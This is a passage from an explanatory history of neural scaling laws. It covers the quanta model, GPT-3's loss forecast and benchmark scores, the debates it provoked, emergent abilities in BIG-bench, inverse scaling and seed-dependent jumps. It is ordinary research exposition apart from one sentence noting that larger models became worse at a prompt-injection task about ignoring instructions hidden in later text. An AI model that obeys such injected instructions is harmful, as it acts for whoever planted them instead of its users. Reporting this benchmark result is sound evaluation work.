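The invented example is a version of a theory from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023). *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* proposes that a network learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, in order of how often each is useful. If the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then the loss above the floor after learning n skills is proportional to n^(−α).

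If we also assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the scaling law's parameter exponent is also α. If the model needs to see some minimum number of examples of each skill, the data exponent is α/(α+1). Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 would imply a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory can predict the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

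Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros added up to an odd number. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss over all subtasks followed a power law. This confirms that the mechanism can work when the data has the right structure.

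Evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of open models. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens in this larger group depend on several skills at once. They concede that smooth learning may be a simpler assumption, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

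They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters the model would have to adjust to predict them better. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory, but also with a loss exponent anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44.

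Later work has left the theory's central assumption in doubt. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the groups often do not match recognisable skills, and that the theory treats skills as independent when some may build on others. Some parts of a network do form suddenly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text and whose appearance during training coincides with a jump in the model's use of context. But in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually developed useful internal features before suddenly mastering a task. A sudden jump in the score can therefore follow a long period of hidden progress, which does not fit well with the idea that a skill is either learned or not.

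Other theories don't assume separate skills. Jared Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma related the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data varies. Halving the spacing between points takes twice as many points on a line but about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions, so a network would improve more slowly as it grew if its data varied along more dimensions.

Many theories, including the quanta model, trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data, such as Zipf's law, the rule that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data contains none. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with randomly placed links, which has no power laws in its data, and the loss still followed a power law. A power law in the loss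 is therefore poor evidence for any particular structure in the data, although this result does not refute the skill theory for language.

Predicting the exponent in advance is harder, and *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that no earlier theory had done it for a modern language model on real text. In the paper's account, more data mainly helps a model use words further back. Distant words are only weakly related, so it takes a lot of text to distinguish the relationship from chance. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance (exponent β) and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context grows (exponent γ). Their theory predicts a data exponent of γ/(2β).

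This gave 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Small transformers trained on each dataset improved at close to the predicted rates. This is the best quantitative support for any of these theories, but the researchers estimated γ from trained language models, so the forecast did not come from the text alone. The theory also covers only the data law, not the parameter or compute laws. The models in the experiments could use at most a few tens of tokens of context, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

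## GPT-3 (2020): a forecast loss and unforecast abilities

The scaling laws of January 2020 were based on models no larger than GPT-2. The GPT-3 paper, published at the end of May, tested them on much larger models. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes to find out whether the loss would keep following a power law and whether scores on language tasks would improve with it. The loss kept following the power law, but only some of the scores rose steadily, while others jumped or hardly moved. Readers of the same graphs disagreed about what OpenAI had achieved.

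### Eight models and one curve

The GPT-3 models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and had almost the same design as GPT-2. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered for similarity to text it already considered good. The rest came from an enlarged WebText, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which included Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but less than half of the Common Crawl text, so it had little opportunity to memorise most of its training text.

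On a graph of loss against compute, each model traces its own curve as it trains. A small model improves quickly and then levels off, and a larger one overtakes it. The scaling law describes the lower edge of all these curves, which is the best loss that a model of any size reaches with a given amount of compute. For this graph OpenAI added six very small models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The fitted curve is

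L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them, and 3,640^(−0.048) is 0.675, so the curve gives a loss of 1.73. At a hundredth of that compute it gives 2.16. The last hundredfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about a fifth.

The 1.73 figure is a point on the curve, not a measured loss, but Brown and colleagues reported only a "slight (if any) departure" from the power law after extending it by two orders of magnitude. The formula OpenAI published in January gives 1.76 for the same compute. The two formulas describe loss on different collections of text, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a forecast from the January formula would have been close.

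A reliable forecast mattered because OpenAI could afford to train the largest model only once. It had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training text, but a bug left some in. Instead of retraining, OpenAI checked whether these had inflated GPT-3's scores by rescoring it on only the questions that shared no long run of words with the training text. This strict test flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. OpenAI marked two results as doubtful and dropped several benchmarks, including four based on Wikipedia.

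### Solved examples in the input

To test GPT-3 with few-shot prompting, OpenAI usually drew solved examples at random from the task's training set, placed them one after another in the input, and added a new question without its answer. The input could hold 2,048 tokens, which limited the number of examples. OpenAI also tested each model with a single example ("one-shot") and with no examples ("zero-shot").

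LAMBADA, the last-word test, shows why examples can help. GPT-2's input did not indicate that the next word should end the sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved ones in front, so that a model could infer that exactly one word was missing. The best previous score was 68.0%, from Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model with 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with them.

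The same examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0%. The model with 1.3 billion parameters also did worse with examples, while every larger model did better. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at learning from what is in their input.

Support for this claim varies by benchmark. On Natural Questions, examples added 5 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 15 for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, they added 12 points for the smaller model and only 7 for GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was slightly smaller than GPT-2, so a model of roughly GPT-2's size could already make good use of examples on some tasks. With GPT-3, the method worked on many more tasks, often well enough to compete with fine-tuned models. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight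 language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a widely used Google model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, although the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

It was also unclear whether GPT-3 was learning a task from the examples it was given or only recognising one it had already met in training. It must have learned translation in training, since 64 example sentences are too few to teach anyone French. To look for evidence of learning on the spot, Brown and colleagues invented tasks that web pages were unlikely to contain, such as recovering "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. It also used made-up words sensibly after seeing a definition. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote of people who "screeghed at each other". The researchers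 thought such tasks were probably learned on the spot but left the general question open.

### Steady, sudden and flat scores

The paper's appendix lists the scores of all eight models, showing how different skills changed with size. Every row below except the last gives the percentage of correct answers when the input included examples. Some of these percentages are rounded to whole numbers. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers when people judged whether a person or a model had written a news article, so a lower figure means a more convincing model.

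| Test | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 | 16 | 27 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 58 | 71 |
| SAT analogies (guessing: 20) | 31 | 40 | 43 | 41 | 48 | 52 | 54 | 65 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
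| ANLI, round 1 (guessing: 33) | 32 | 33 | 31 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 37 |
| People spotting machine-written news (guessing: 50) | 76 | 61 | 68 | 62 | 62 | 60 | 55 | 52 |

The columns are unevenly spaced in model size. Each model up to 13 billion parameters is two or three times as large as the one before it, but GPT-3 is more than 13 times as large as the next largest model. A score that rises by the same amount with each doubling in size will therefore seem to leap in the last column. On the SAT analogies, from an American college entrance exam, the models gained about 3.4 points per doubling up to 13 billion parameters and 3.1 after that, so GPT-3's gain was roughly in line with the earlier trend. It still beat the average applicant, who got 57%. On TriviaQA, the gain per doubling halved, from about 7.5 points to 3.7.

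The spacing between model sizes does not explain the jumps in arithmetic. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12% to 56% when model size roughly doubled, from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. Accuracy on three-digit addition jumped at the next model size. A forecaster who had the results for the 13-billion-parameter model might well have guessed that larger models would learn longer sums, but could hardly have guessed how large they would need to be.

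GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in its test and found 17. Many of the wrong answers came from not carrying a one, a mistake typical of someone working out the sum. Accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and 9% on five-digit sums. All these scores count only fully correct answers, which matters for the later argument over whether such jumps are real.

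In the news experiment, about 80 Americans per model judged whether articles of roughly 200 words were written by a person or a model. The models had been given a headline, a subheading and three earlier articles as examples. People identified 86% of the articles correctly when the model was deliberately bad, but only 52% when it was GPT-3, which is close to chance. They also scored 52% on GPT-3 with articles of about 500 words. Accuracy tended to fall as model size increased, though not steadily. Because guessing alone gives 50%, the test also has almost no room to show an improvement over GPT-3.

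GPT-3 was weakest where it had to compare two pieces of text. ANLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its makers chose the questions to be hard for language models. Every model smaller than GPT-3 scored at about the level of guessing, and GPT-3 only slightly better. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 got 49.4% where guessing gets 50%. It scored 36.5 on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and sums, against 89.1 for the best fine-tuned system. It could hardly ever spell a reversed word forwards. It also had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, despite beating the previous record on a benchmark of physical common sense. (That benchmark was one of the two results marked as doubtful.)

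Brown and colleagues suggested that some of these failures may occur because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right. Models that use context from both directions might be better at comparing sentences. If so, the weakness came from GPT-3's design, and extrapolating from smaller GPT-3 models would be little help in predicting how soon another kind of model might overcome it.

### The argument that scaling had stalled

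Shortly before the GPT-3 paper, Yonatan Bisk, Ari Holtzman and colleagues argued in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) that making models even larger was the wrong strategy. They noted that one recent record-holder on the LAMBADA test was twice the size of another but scored only 1.5 points higher. They wrote that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted this and replied that the path still looked promising, since GPT-3 had gained 8 points on the same test without being given examples.

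The reply is weaker than it looks. GPT-3 is about 3.4 doublings larger than Turing-NLG, so a rate of 1.5 points per doubling would have raised the record from 68% to 73%, not far short of GPT-3's 76.2%. OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model, though smaller than Turing-NLG, reached 72.5%, so some of the gain over the old record came from something other than size, perhaps the training text. The zero-shot score rose by about one point per doubling between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so Bisk and colleagues were right that returns were small on the test as people had been running it.

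But their conclusion did not follow. Given solved examples, a model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 78.1% on LAMBADA, higher than GPT-3 scored without them, even though such examples had either not helped the smallest models or lowered their scores. The same increase in size that added one point per doubling to LAMBADA scores also raised accuracy on three-digit addition from 8% to 80%. Diminishing returns on an established benchmark were a poor guide to how a larger model would perform on tasks that smaller models could not do at all.

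OpenAI's researchers had just extended the scaling law, but they also conceded that scaling up pure text prediction would probably hit limits. In their section on limitations, they cited the same paper by Bisk and colleagues on the lack of contact with the physical world. They suggested supplementing text prediction by learning goals from people, using reinforcement learning and adding images.

### From a quiet release to the public demonstrations

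The GPT-3 paper attracted little attention at first, although GPT-2, a far weaker model, had made headlines. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that OpenAI had published no accompanying blog post and that the little discussion of the paper had been mostly dismissive.

One early response was "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", a post on the discussion site LessWrong by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous machine-learning practitioner who had used GPT-2 extensively to generate text. He considered the work a decent study of a larger transformer, similar to others from the previous two years. He thought the name would lead people to expect as large an advance as GPT-2 had been, and he wanted to head off the hype.

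Much of the dispute that followed was about few-shot prompting. In nostalgebraist's view, the smooth average over 42 benchmarks hid great differences between tasks. The loss improved very regularly, but on many tasks he saw no clear trend towards much better few-shot performance in still larger models. He also doubted that the method was useful. In his own work, spending a few days preparing labelled examples and fine-tuning a model usually gave better results than he could get otherwise. Few-shot prompting replaced that work with a search for the right wording, and it required far more computation.

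He thought that GPT-2 already had wide knowledge and a subtle command of words, which a person could see by using it, and that the paper's artificial tests measured these clumsily. He therefore learned little from seeing a model with a hundred times as many parameters pass some of them. His objection is unusual because it makes GPT-3 less surprising by crediting GPT-2 with more ability.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that GPT-2's creators had in effect predicted that scaling up the same design would bring more impressive and more general abilities, and OpenAI had now confirmed it. Another commenter said he had believed this without quite feeling it. He had suspected that some unknown obstacle would stop the easy gains, and the paper raised his confidence from 60% to 90% that language models could be scaled up. A result that is exactly on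 trend can still be important news to someone who was unsure the trend would hold.

A third reader asked nostalgebraist what he would have predicted beforehand for a 175-billion-parameter model. He answered that it would model language better and score better on tasks, but that a large gap would remain between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. This was broadly correct, but he gave no figures, so his prediction fits a model that gets 10% of three-digit sums right as well as one that gets 80%. His critic pointed to several tasks on which smaller models had made no progress and GPT-3 had succeeded. If performance can stay flat as models grow and then suddenly improve, the lack of progress on other tasks, such as WiC, was only weak evidence that larger models would keep failing, though this doesn't mean they would succeed.

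According to a comment on the post, a user named Matt Brockman soon closed about half of the gap to fine-tuned models on WiC by rewording the input. OpenAI had tried several wordings without success. GPT-3's chance-level score on WiC was therefore partly due to the wording, and some of the flat lines in the paper may have been too. In a later review of his post, nostalgebraist withdrew some points but said he still endorsed most of his criticisms.

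Gwern drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the paper. He admitted that he was surprised, because he had taken several large models of 2019 and early 2020 as signs that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its loss was still falling as forecast. He called its ability to pick up tasks from a few examples a "qualitative leap" and thought the standard benchmarks had largely failed to capture it. The scores on Penn Treebank or LAMBADA would not have led anyone to expect the jokes, poems and mostly working programming tutorials that he saw GPT-3 produce.

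Gwern's explanation for how abilities could jump while the loss fell smoothly resembles the argument from rare skills. A model first learns spelling and common words, which lowers the loss a lot. Later it learns things like which pronoun goes with a name. He estimated that a model that always gets this right would be less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guesses, though any reader would notice the difference. On this view, a model learns most of what people call reasoning during the last small reductions in loss. Gwern had long found the argument suspiciously neat, since a model might need impossible amounts of text or computation to get that far. After GPT-3, he was persuaded that the method worked at a price somebody could pay.

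He overstated the drop in loss. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that the loss had halved. But the 3.3 is in bits (base-2 logarithms), while OpenAI's formula uses natural logarithms. In the same units GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the reduction is about a quarter, though the two values come from different collections of text. The large change in behaviour therefore came with an even smaller change in loss than he thought. Extending OpenAI's curve, he calculated that a thousand times more compute would bring the loss to about 1.24, but he did not know what a model with that loss would be able to do, and he knew of nobody who did. He also had not heard of anyone who had predicted in numbers that these abilities would appear at GPT-3's scale.

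Public interest arrived in July 2020, after OpenAI had let a limited number of outsiders use GPT-3 through an API, which lets other people's programs send text to the model and receive its reply. Gwern describes users who were soon showing that GPT-3 could write enough web code to operate a browser, which the paper had not tested. Many people were surprised by these untested uses and only then noticed that anything had changed, although the model was essentially the one whose benchmark results had come out two months earlier.

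Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that month that the hype was "way too much", and that GPT-3 was impressive but had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. In August, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published a selection of such mistakes in *MIT Technology Review*. They gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote that the person was now dead. They concluded that it had learned how words relate to each other but not how the world works. Because they had picked hard questions, their examples do not show how often GPT-3 failed.

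### Two meanings of "on trend"

In late 2021, Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated in writing whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden steps. GPT-3 was one of the cases they disagreed about. Christiano considered it more or less continuous with earlier models, judging by how measurable quantities such as loss and benchmark performance change as developers spend more on training. Yudkowsky cared about abilities, and he objected that the smooth trend in loss had not shown which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

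Christiano's and Yudkowsky's positions each fit some of the results in the GPT-3 paper. Christiano's is hard to dispute for the loss, since OpenAI had published the formula beforehand. It also fits TriviaQA and the SAT analogies, where the gains were steady. Yudkowsky's fits arithmetic and the removal of inserted symbols, and it fits the browser demonstrations even better. These results don't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks, and other tasks would have given a different mixture of smooth and sudden gains.

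GPT-3's predictability also depends on whether it is plotted against compute or date. Its loss lies on the line for compute, but the model arrived earlier than the trend over time implied. Brown and colleagues list the largest language models of the preceding two years, which had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, doubling roughly every three months. At that rate, a further tenfold increase would have taken until about the end of 2020, but GPT-3 arrived in May. Gwern noted that in late October no other comparable model had yet passed 17 billion parameters. Someone who followed the published models month by month therefore had good reason to be surprised by GPT-3, unless they knew how much OpenAI had decided to spend on training, which a scaling law could not predict.

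Gwern observed in December 2020 that almost no researcher had gone on record about which specific abilities a model with one trillion or ten trillion parameters would have. One attempt to connect the smooth loss to the uneven scores was *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a post that fitted the eight models' accuracy in 11 categories of task against their loss, then used the January scaling laws to project the loss of larger models. Model size would have been a misleading guide, because OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the smaller ones. The method produced forecasts that could be tested, but it assumed that scores would continue along the curve suggested by the smaller models, and that assumption had just failed badly for three-digit addition.

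## Abilities that appeared suddenly with scale

By early 2022 several other companies had trained models as large as GPT-3, so researchers could check whether sudden gains like the one in three-digit addition also occurred in models from outside OpenAI. Ganguli and colleagues gathered a few cases in February, and much larger collections followed within months. There is stronger evidence for the cases themselves than for the conclusion many readers drew from them, that nobody could have predicted a score that stays flat and then rises.

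### Smooth averages and abrupt skills

A model's overall ability is easier to predict than its individual skills, so a company can count on a larger model being better overall without knowing which skills it will gain. Ganguli and colleagues thought this gave companies a strong reason to keep building larger models, because the general return on their investment was predictable, but also made the harm from any particular model hard to foresee.

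The paper's test of predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend illustrates the risk, although this ability improved gradually with model size. The largest model was 63% accurate, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk. When the input mentioned race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

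"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three examples of abrupt gains: GPT-3's arithmetic, Gopher's rise on MMLU from near chance to 60%, and Google models' ability to write short computer programs. The share of the Google models' programs that worked rose very little over two orders of magnitude of model size, then went from 6% to 13% when size doubled from 68 to 137 billion parameters.

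*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the programming test, reported a steadier trend. Crowd workers wrote 974 beginners' problems in Python for the test. A model wrote 80 programs for each test problem, and the problem counted as solved if at least one program passed three checks. The largest model solved 59.6% of the problems, and scores rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling in model size. Ganguli and colleagues cited the share of all programs that passed, which is a much stricter measure because a model that gets a problem right on only 1% of its attempts has a 55% chance of at least one success in 80.

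Even on the stricter measure, a rise from 6% to 13% is a small jump. A score proportional to model size would also double between 68 and 137 billion parameters, and it would stay below 1% for every model under 10 billion. On a graph with a logarithmic size axis, that looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

### Two measures of suddenness

BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks published in June 2022, let researchers look for sudden gains across many tasks at once. The tasks include finding checkmate in one move, guessing a film from emojis and matching Swahili proverbs to English ones. They share a common format, so researchers could give the same questions to models of many sizes, usually with a few solved examples.

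Its makers defined two measures to sort the resulting curves. List the scores from the smallest model to the largest, and call each change from one model to the next a step. The overall gain is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score belongs to the larger of the two models. Then

linearity = gain / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = gain / √(median of the squared steps)

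One enormous step raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median, so a sudden curve has low linearity and high breakthroughness. For eight models that improve in equal steps, both measures equal 7. The eight GPT-3 models give these values:

| Test | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Three-digit addition | 2.9 | 267 |

The measures separate the two tests clearly, but the 267 is only a rough figure because it depends on a median step of 0.3 percentage points among small models that could hardly add. With a median step of 0.2, it would be 401. The formulas also use the order of the models but not their sizes, so a wide gap in size before the largest model can make a steady trend look like a breakthrough.

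The BIG-bench team reported that tasks with gradual gains mostly depended on knowledge or memorisation, while tasks with sudden gains often had several steps or a scoring rule that gave no credit to an answer with a small mistake.

### The survey of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* appeared in the same month and gave the pattern its lasting name. Jason Wei of Google and 15 co-authors took the idea from "More Is Different" (1972), an essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a large enough quantitative change can produce a qualitative one. They defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and they looked for scores that were near chance up to some model size and well above chance beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition but notes that critics attribute the suddenness to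 the choice of metric.

The researchers found most of their examples by looking through published results for curves of this shape, which shows that such curves exist but not how common they are. BIG-bench gave them a better sample. Two of them sorted all 210 of its tasks by hand:

- 67 were emergent, 25 of them with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA and another 42 only with PaLM, a later and larger Google family
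- 58 improved smoothly
- 45 stayed flat, with no model better than chance
- 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because the results were too noisy or the scores fell with size.

So about a third of the tasks were emergent. The researchers admitted that deciding what counts as "near chance" was subjective.

They also compared kinds of task and found that those about analogies, word senses, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotions were most often emergent. A relatively small share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, which surprised the researchers because some of the earliest examples of emergence were in arithmetic. These results fit poorly with the idea that sudden gains occur mainly on problems with several steps, but the percentages are unreliable because most categories had fewer than twenty tasks.

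The table lists some of the reported thresholds. Each threshold is the smallest model in its family that showed the ability or benefited from the method.

| Ability or method | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
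| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Comparing word meanings (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning to write out steps, eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
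| Judging whether its own answers are true | Anthropic's models | 52 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ |

The last four rows are methods, which the survey counted as emergent if they had no effect on smaller models or made them worse. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include the working, so the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. With LaMDA, this beat ordinary prompting only at about 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning on instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Someone who tried either method on a small model would have had good reason to give up on it, so even thorough tests of a small model can be a poor guide to what people will get out of a large one.

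PaLM beat chance on the Word in Context (WiC) benchmark once Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters. GPT-3 had scored at chance, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause. That explanation failed because PaLM has the same kind of design.

The researchers expected better data and training methods to lower the thresholds, and they did not claim that an ability requires any particular model size. Fine-tuning on instructions, for example, soon worked in a model with 11 billion parameters and a somewhat different design. They warned that some abilities might never appear, or might appear and then level off below a useful standard. They had few explanations for the sudden gains. A problem with many sequential steps may need a network with enough layers, and all-or-nothing scoring may hide gradual progress on long answers. But they considered the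 scoring explanation incomplete, because performance also jumped on many multiple-choice tasks.

### Scores that fall as models grow

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. In 2022 researchers led by Ian McKenzie and Ethan Perez ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered $250,000 in prizes for finding such tasks. Entrants could test their questions on GPT-3 models, and the organisers then tried them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to catch questions that only exploited a quirk of OpenAI's models. The contest drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher prize.

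The winning tasks are easy for people, and hired workers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the questions they checked. *Inverse Scaling* proposes four causes of the models' failures:

- Memorised text can override the instructions. When the task was to repeat a sentence containing a mistake, larger models more often corrected it.
- Models can imitate faulty reasoning in their training text. One task required them to conclude from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false.
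- An easier task can distract from the real one. In a task called NeQA, the entrants added "not" to ordinary questions, and models tended to answer the originals.
- Correct examples can mislead. In Hindsight Neglect, the question is whether a bet was worth taking. In every solved example the good bets also happened to win, so a model could learn to judge by the outcome.

All of these models got better at next-token prediction as they grew, but a lower loss does not guarantee improvement on every task. It can make some failures more likely, because a model that has learned ordinary text more thoroughly is also more likely to produce it when asked for something else.

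But many of the downward trends did not last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on the eleven tasks. Its largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. With scale, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. The researchers tentatively suggested that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models learn the distracting one, and large models learn to ignore it.

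Suppose each NeQA question has two options. A small model that picks at random scores 50%. A larger model that would answer 80% of the original questions correctly, but ignores the "not", scores 20%. If it also processed the "not" correctly, it would score 80%. Getting better at the original questions therefore lowers a model's NeQA score until it can process the negation, and raises it after that.

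The recovery was often partial. In several of the six cases, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, and on NeQA even the best model was close to chance. Some reversals were to be expected, because the contest had selected tasks on which the models then available got worse with scale. Adding a single solved example to the input turned the four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped curves, so the declines occurred partly because the models were performing a different task from the one intended.

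Performance can also improve with size and then get worse, as it did on Prompt Injection, a task about ignoring instructions hidden in later text. A forecaster who extrapolates from smaller models can therefore get even the direction of the trend wrong.

### From "flat, then rising" to "unpredictable"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defines emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller models lack, and concludes that extrapolating the smaller models' scores cannot predict them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a review of later work, still describes such abilities as difficult to foresee in this way. This is almost true by definition when the only evidence is a set of scores at chance. But more models or a different measurement might have given some warning.

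Many of the curves had very few data points. PaLM came in three sizes, each trained with about eight or nine times the compute of the one before, and 42 of the 67 emergent BIG-bench tasks first emerged with PaLM. The largest Gopher model was 5.3 doublings bigger than the next largest. If the MMLU score climbed steadily from 25% to 60% over that gap, it rose by 6.6 percentage points per doubling, slightly less than the smaller GPT-3 models gained on TriviaQA, where progress looked gradual.

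Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, filled such gaps by testing copies of models saved at many stages of training. They used OPT, a family of models from Meta with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Across 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, average accuracy tracked a model's perplexity on general text almost regardless of its size. Six tasks seemed to show breakthroughs when the researchers compared only finished models, but performance on them improved fairly continuously once the researchers added the intermediate copies.

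This is good evidence that some jumps came from gaps between the models. But Xia and colleagues tested only one model family, and only on multiple-choice questions, and the curves for individual tasks were noisy. They agreed that it remained difficult to predict how a particular task would improve. A smooth curve can still turn upwards at a point nobody expected. Accuracy on the six breakthrough tasks rose sharply only when perplexity fell below about 8.

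Abilities can also depend on differences between model families other than scale. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model had not, even though it was smaller than both and took less compute to train. Those 14 are a third of the tasks that first emerged with PaLM. PaLM's training text contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and the model processed numbers digit by digit, either of which might have helped. A forecaster would have needed to know about these changes as well as the compute budget.

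Scores at chance can also hide progress. The survey's researchers examined six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that the loss on the right answers was already falling in models whose scores had not changed. On multiple-choice questions, this may be of little use to a forecaster, because the loss can fall without the model learning anything about the answers. A model that knows nothing about a set of two-option questions and gives 90% to one option at random has an average loss of 1.20. A model that gives both options 50% knows just as little, but its loss is 0.69. The researchers observed something similar in the three multiple-choice tasks they examined: larger models gave less extreme probabilities, so the loss improved for right and wrong answers alike. Accuracy rose substantially only when the two losses began to diverge. Xia and colleagues saw the same late divergence in OPT. The gap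 between the losses on right and wrong answers is therefore more relevant than the loss on the right answer alone, but it gave little early warning in these cases.

Whether an ability appears suddenly can also depend on luck, because developers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models generalising well and others failing. On a similar counting task, performance improved smoothly with model size for one seed and jumped suddenly for another, with the same data and settings.

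As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result changed abruptly. Successful and failed runs still formed two separate groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the choice of metric did not create the division. They found the same division in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after randomly resetting part of it and training it further. They did this with 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version, each with a different reset. Some copies scored close to zero on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required form, while others reached the level of guessing or better. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around that level or above.

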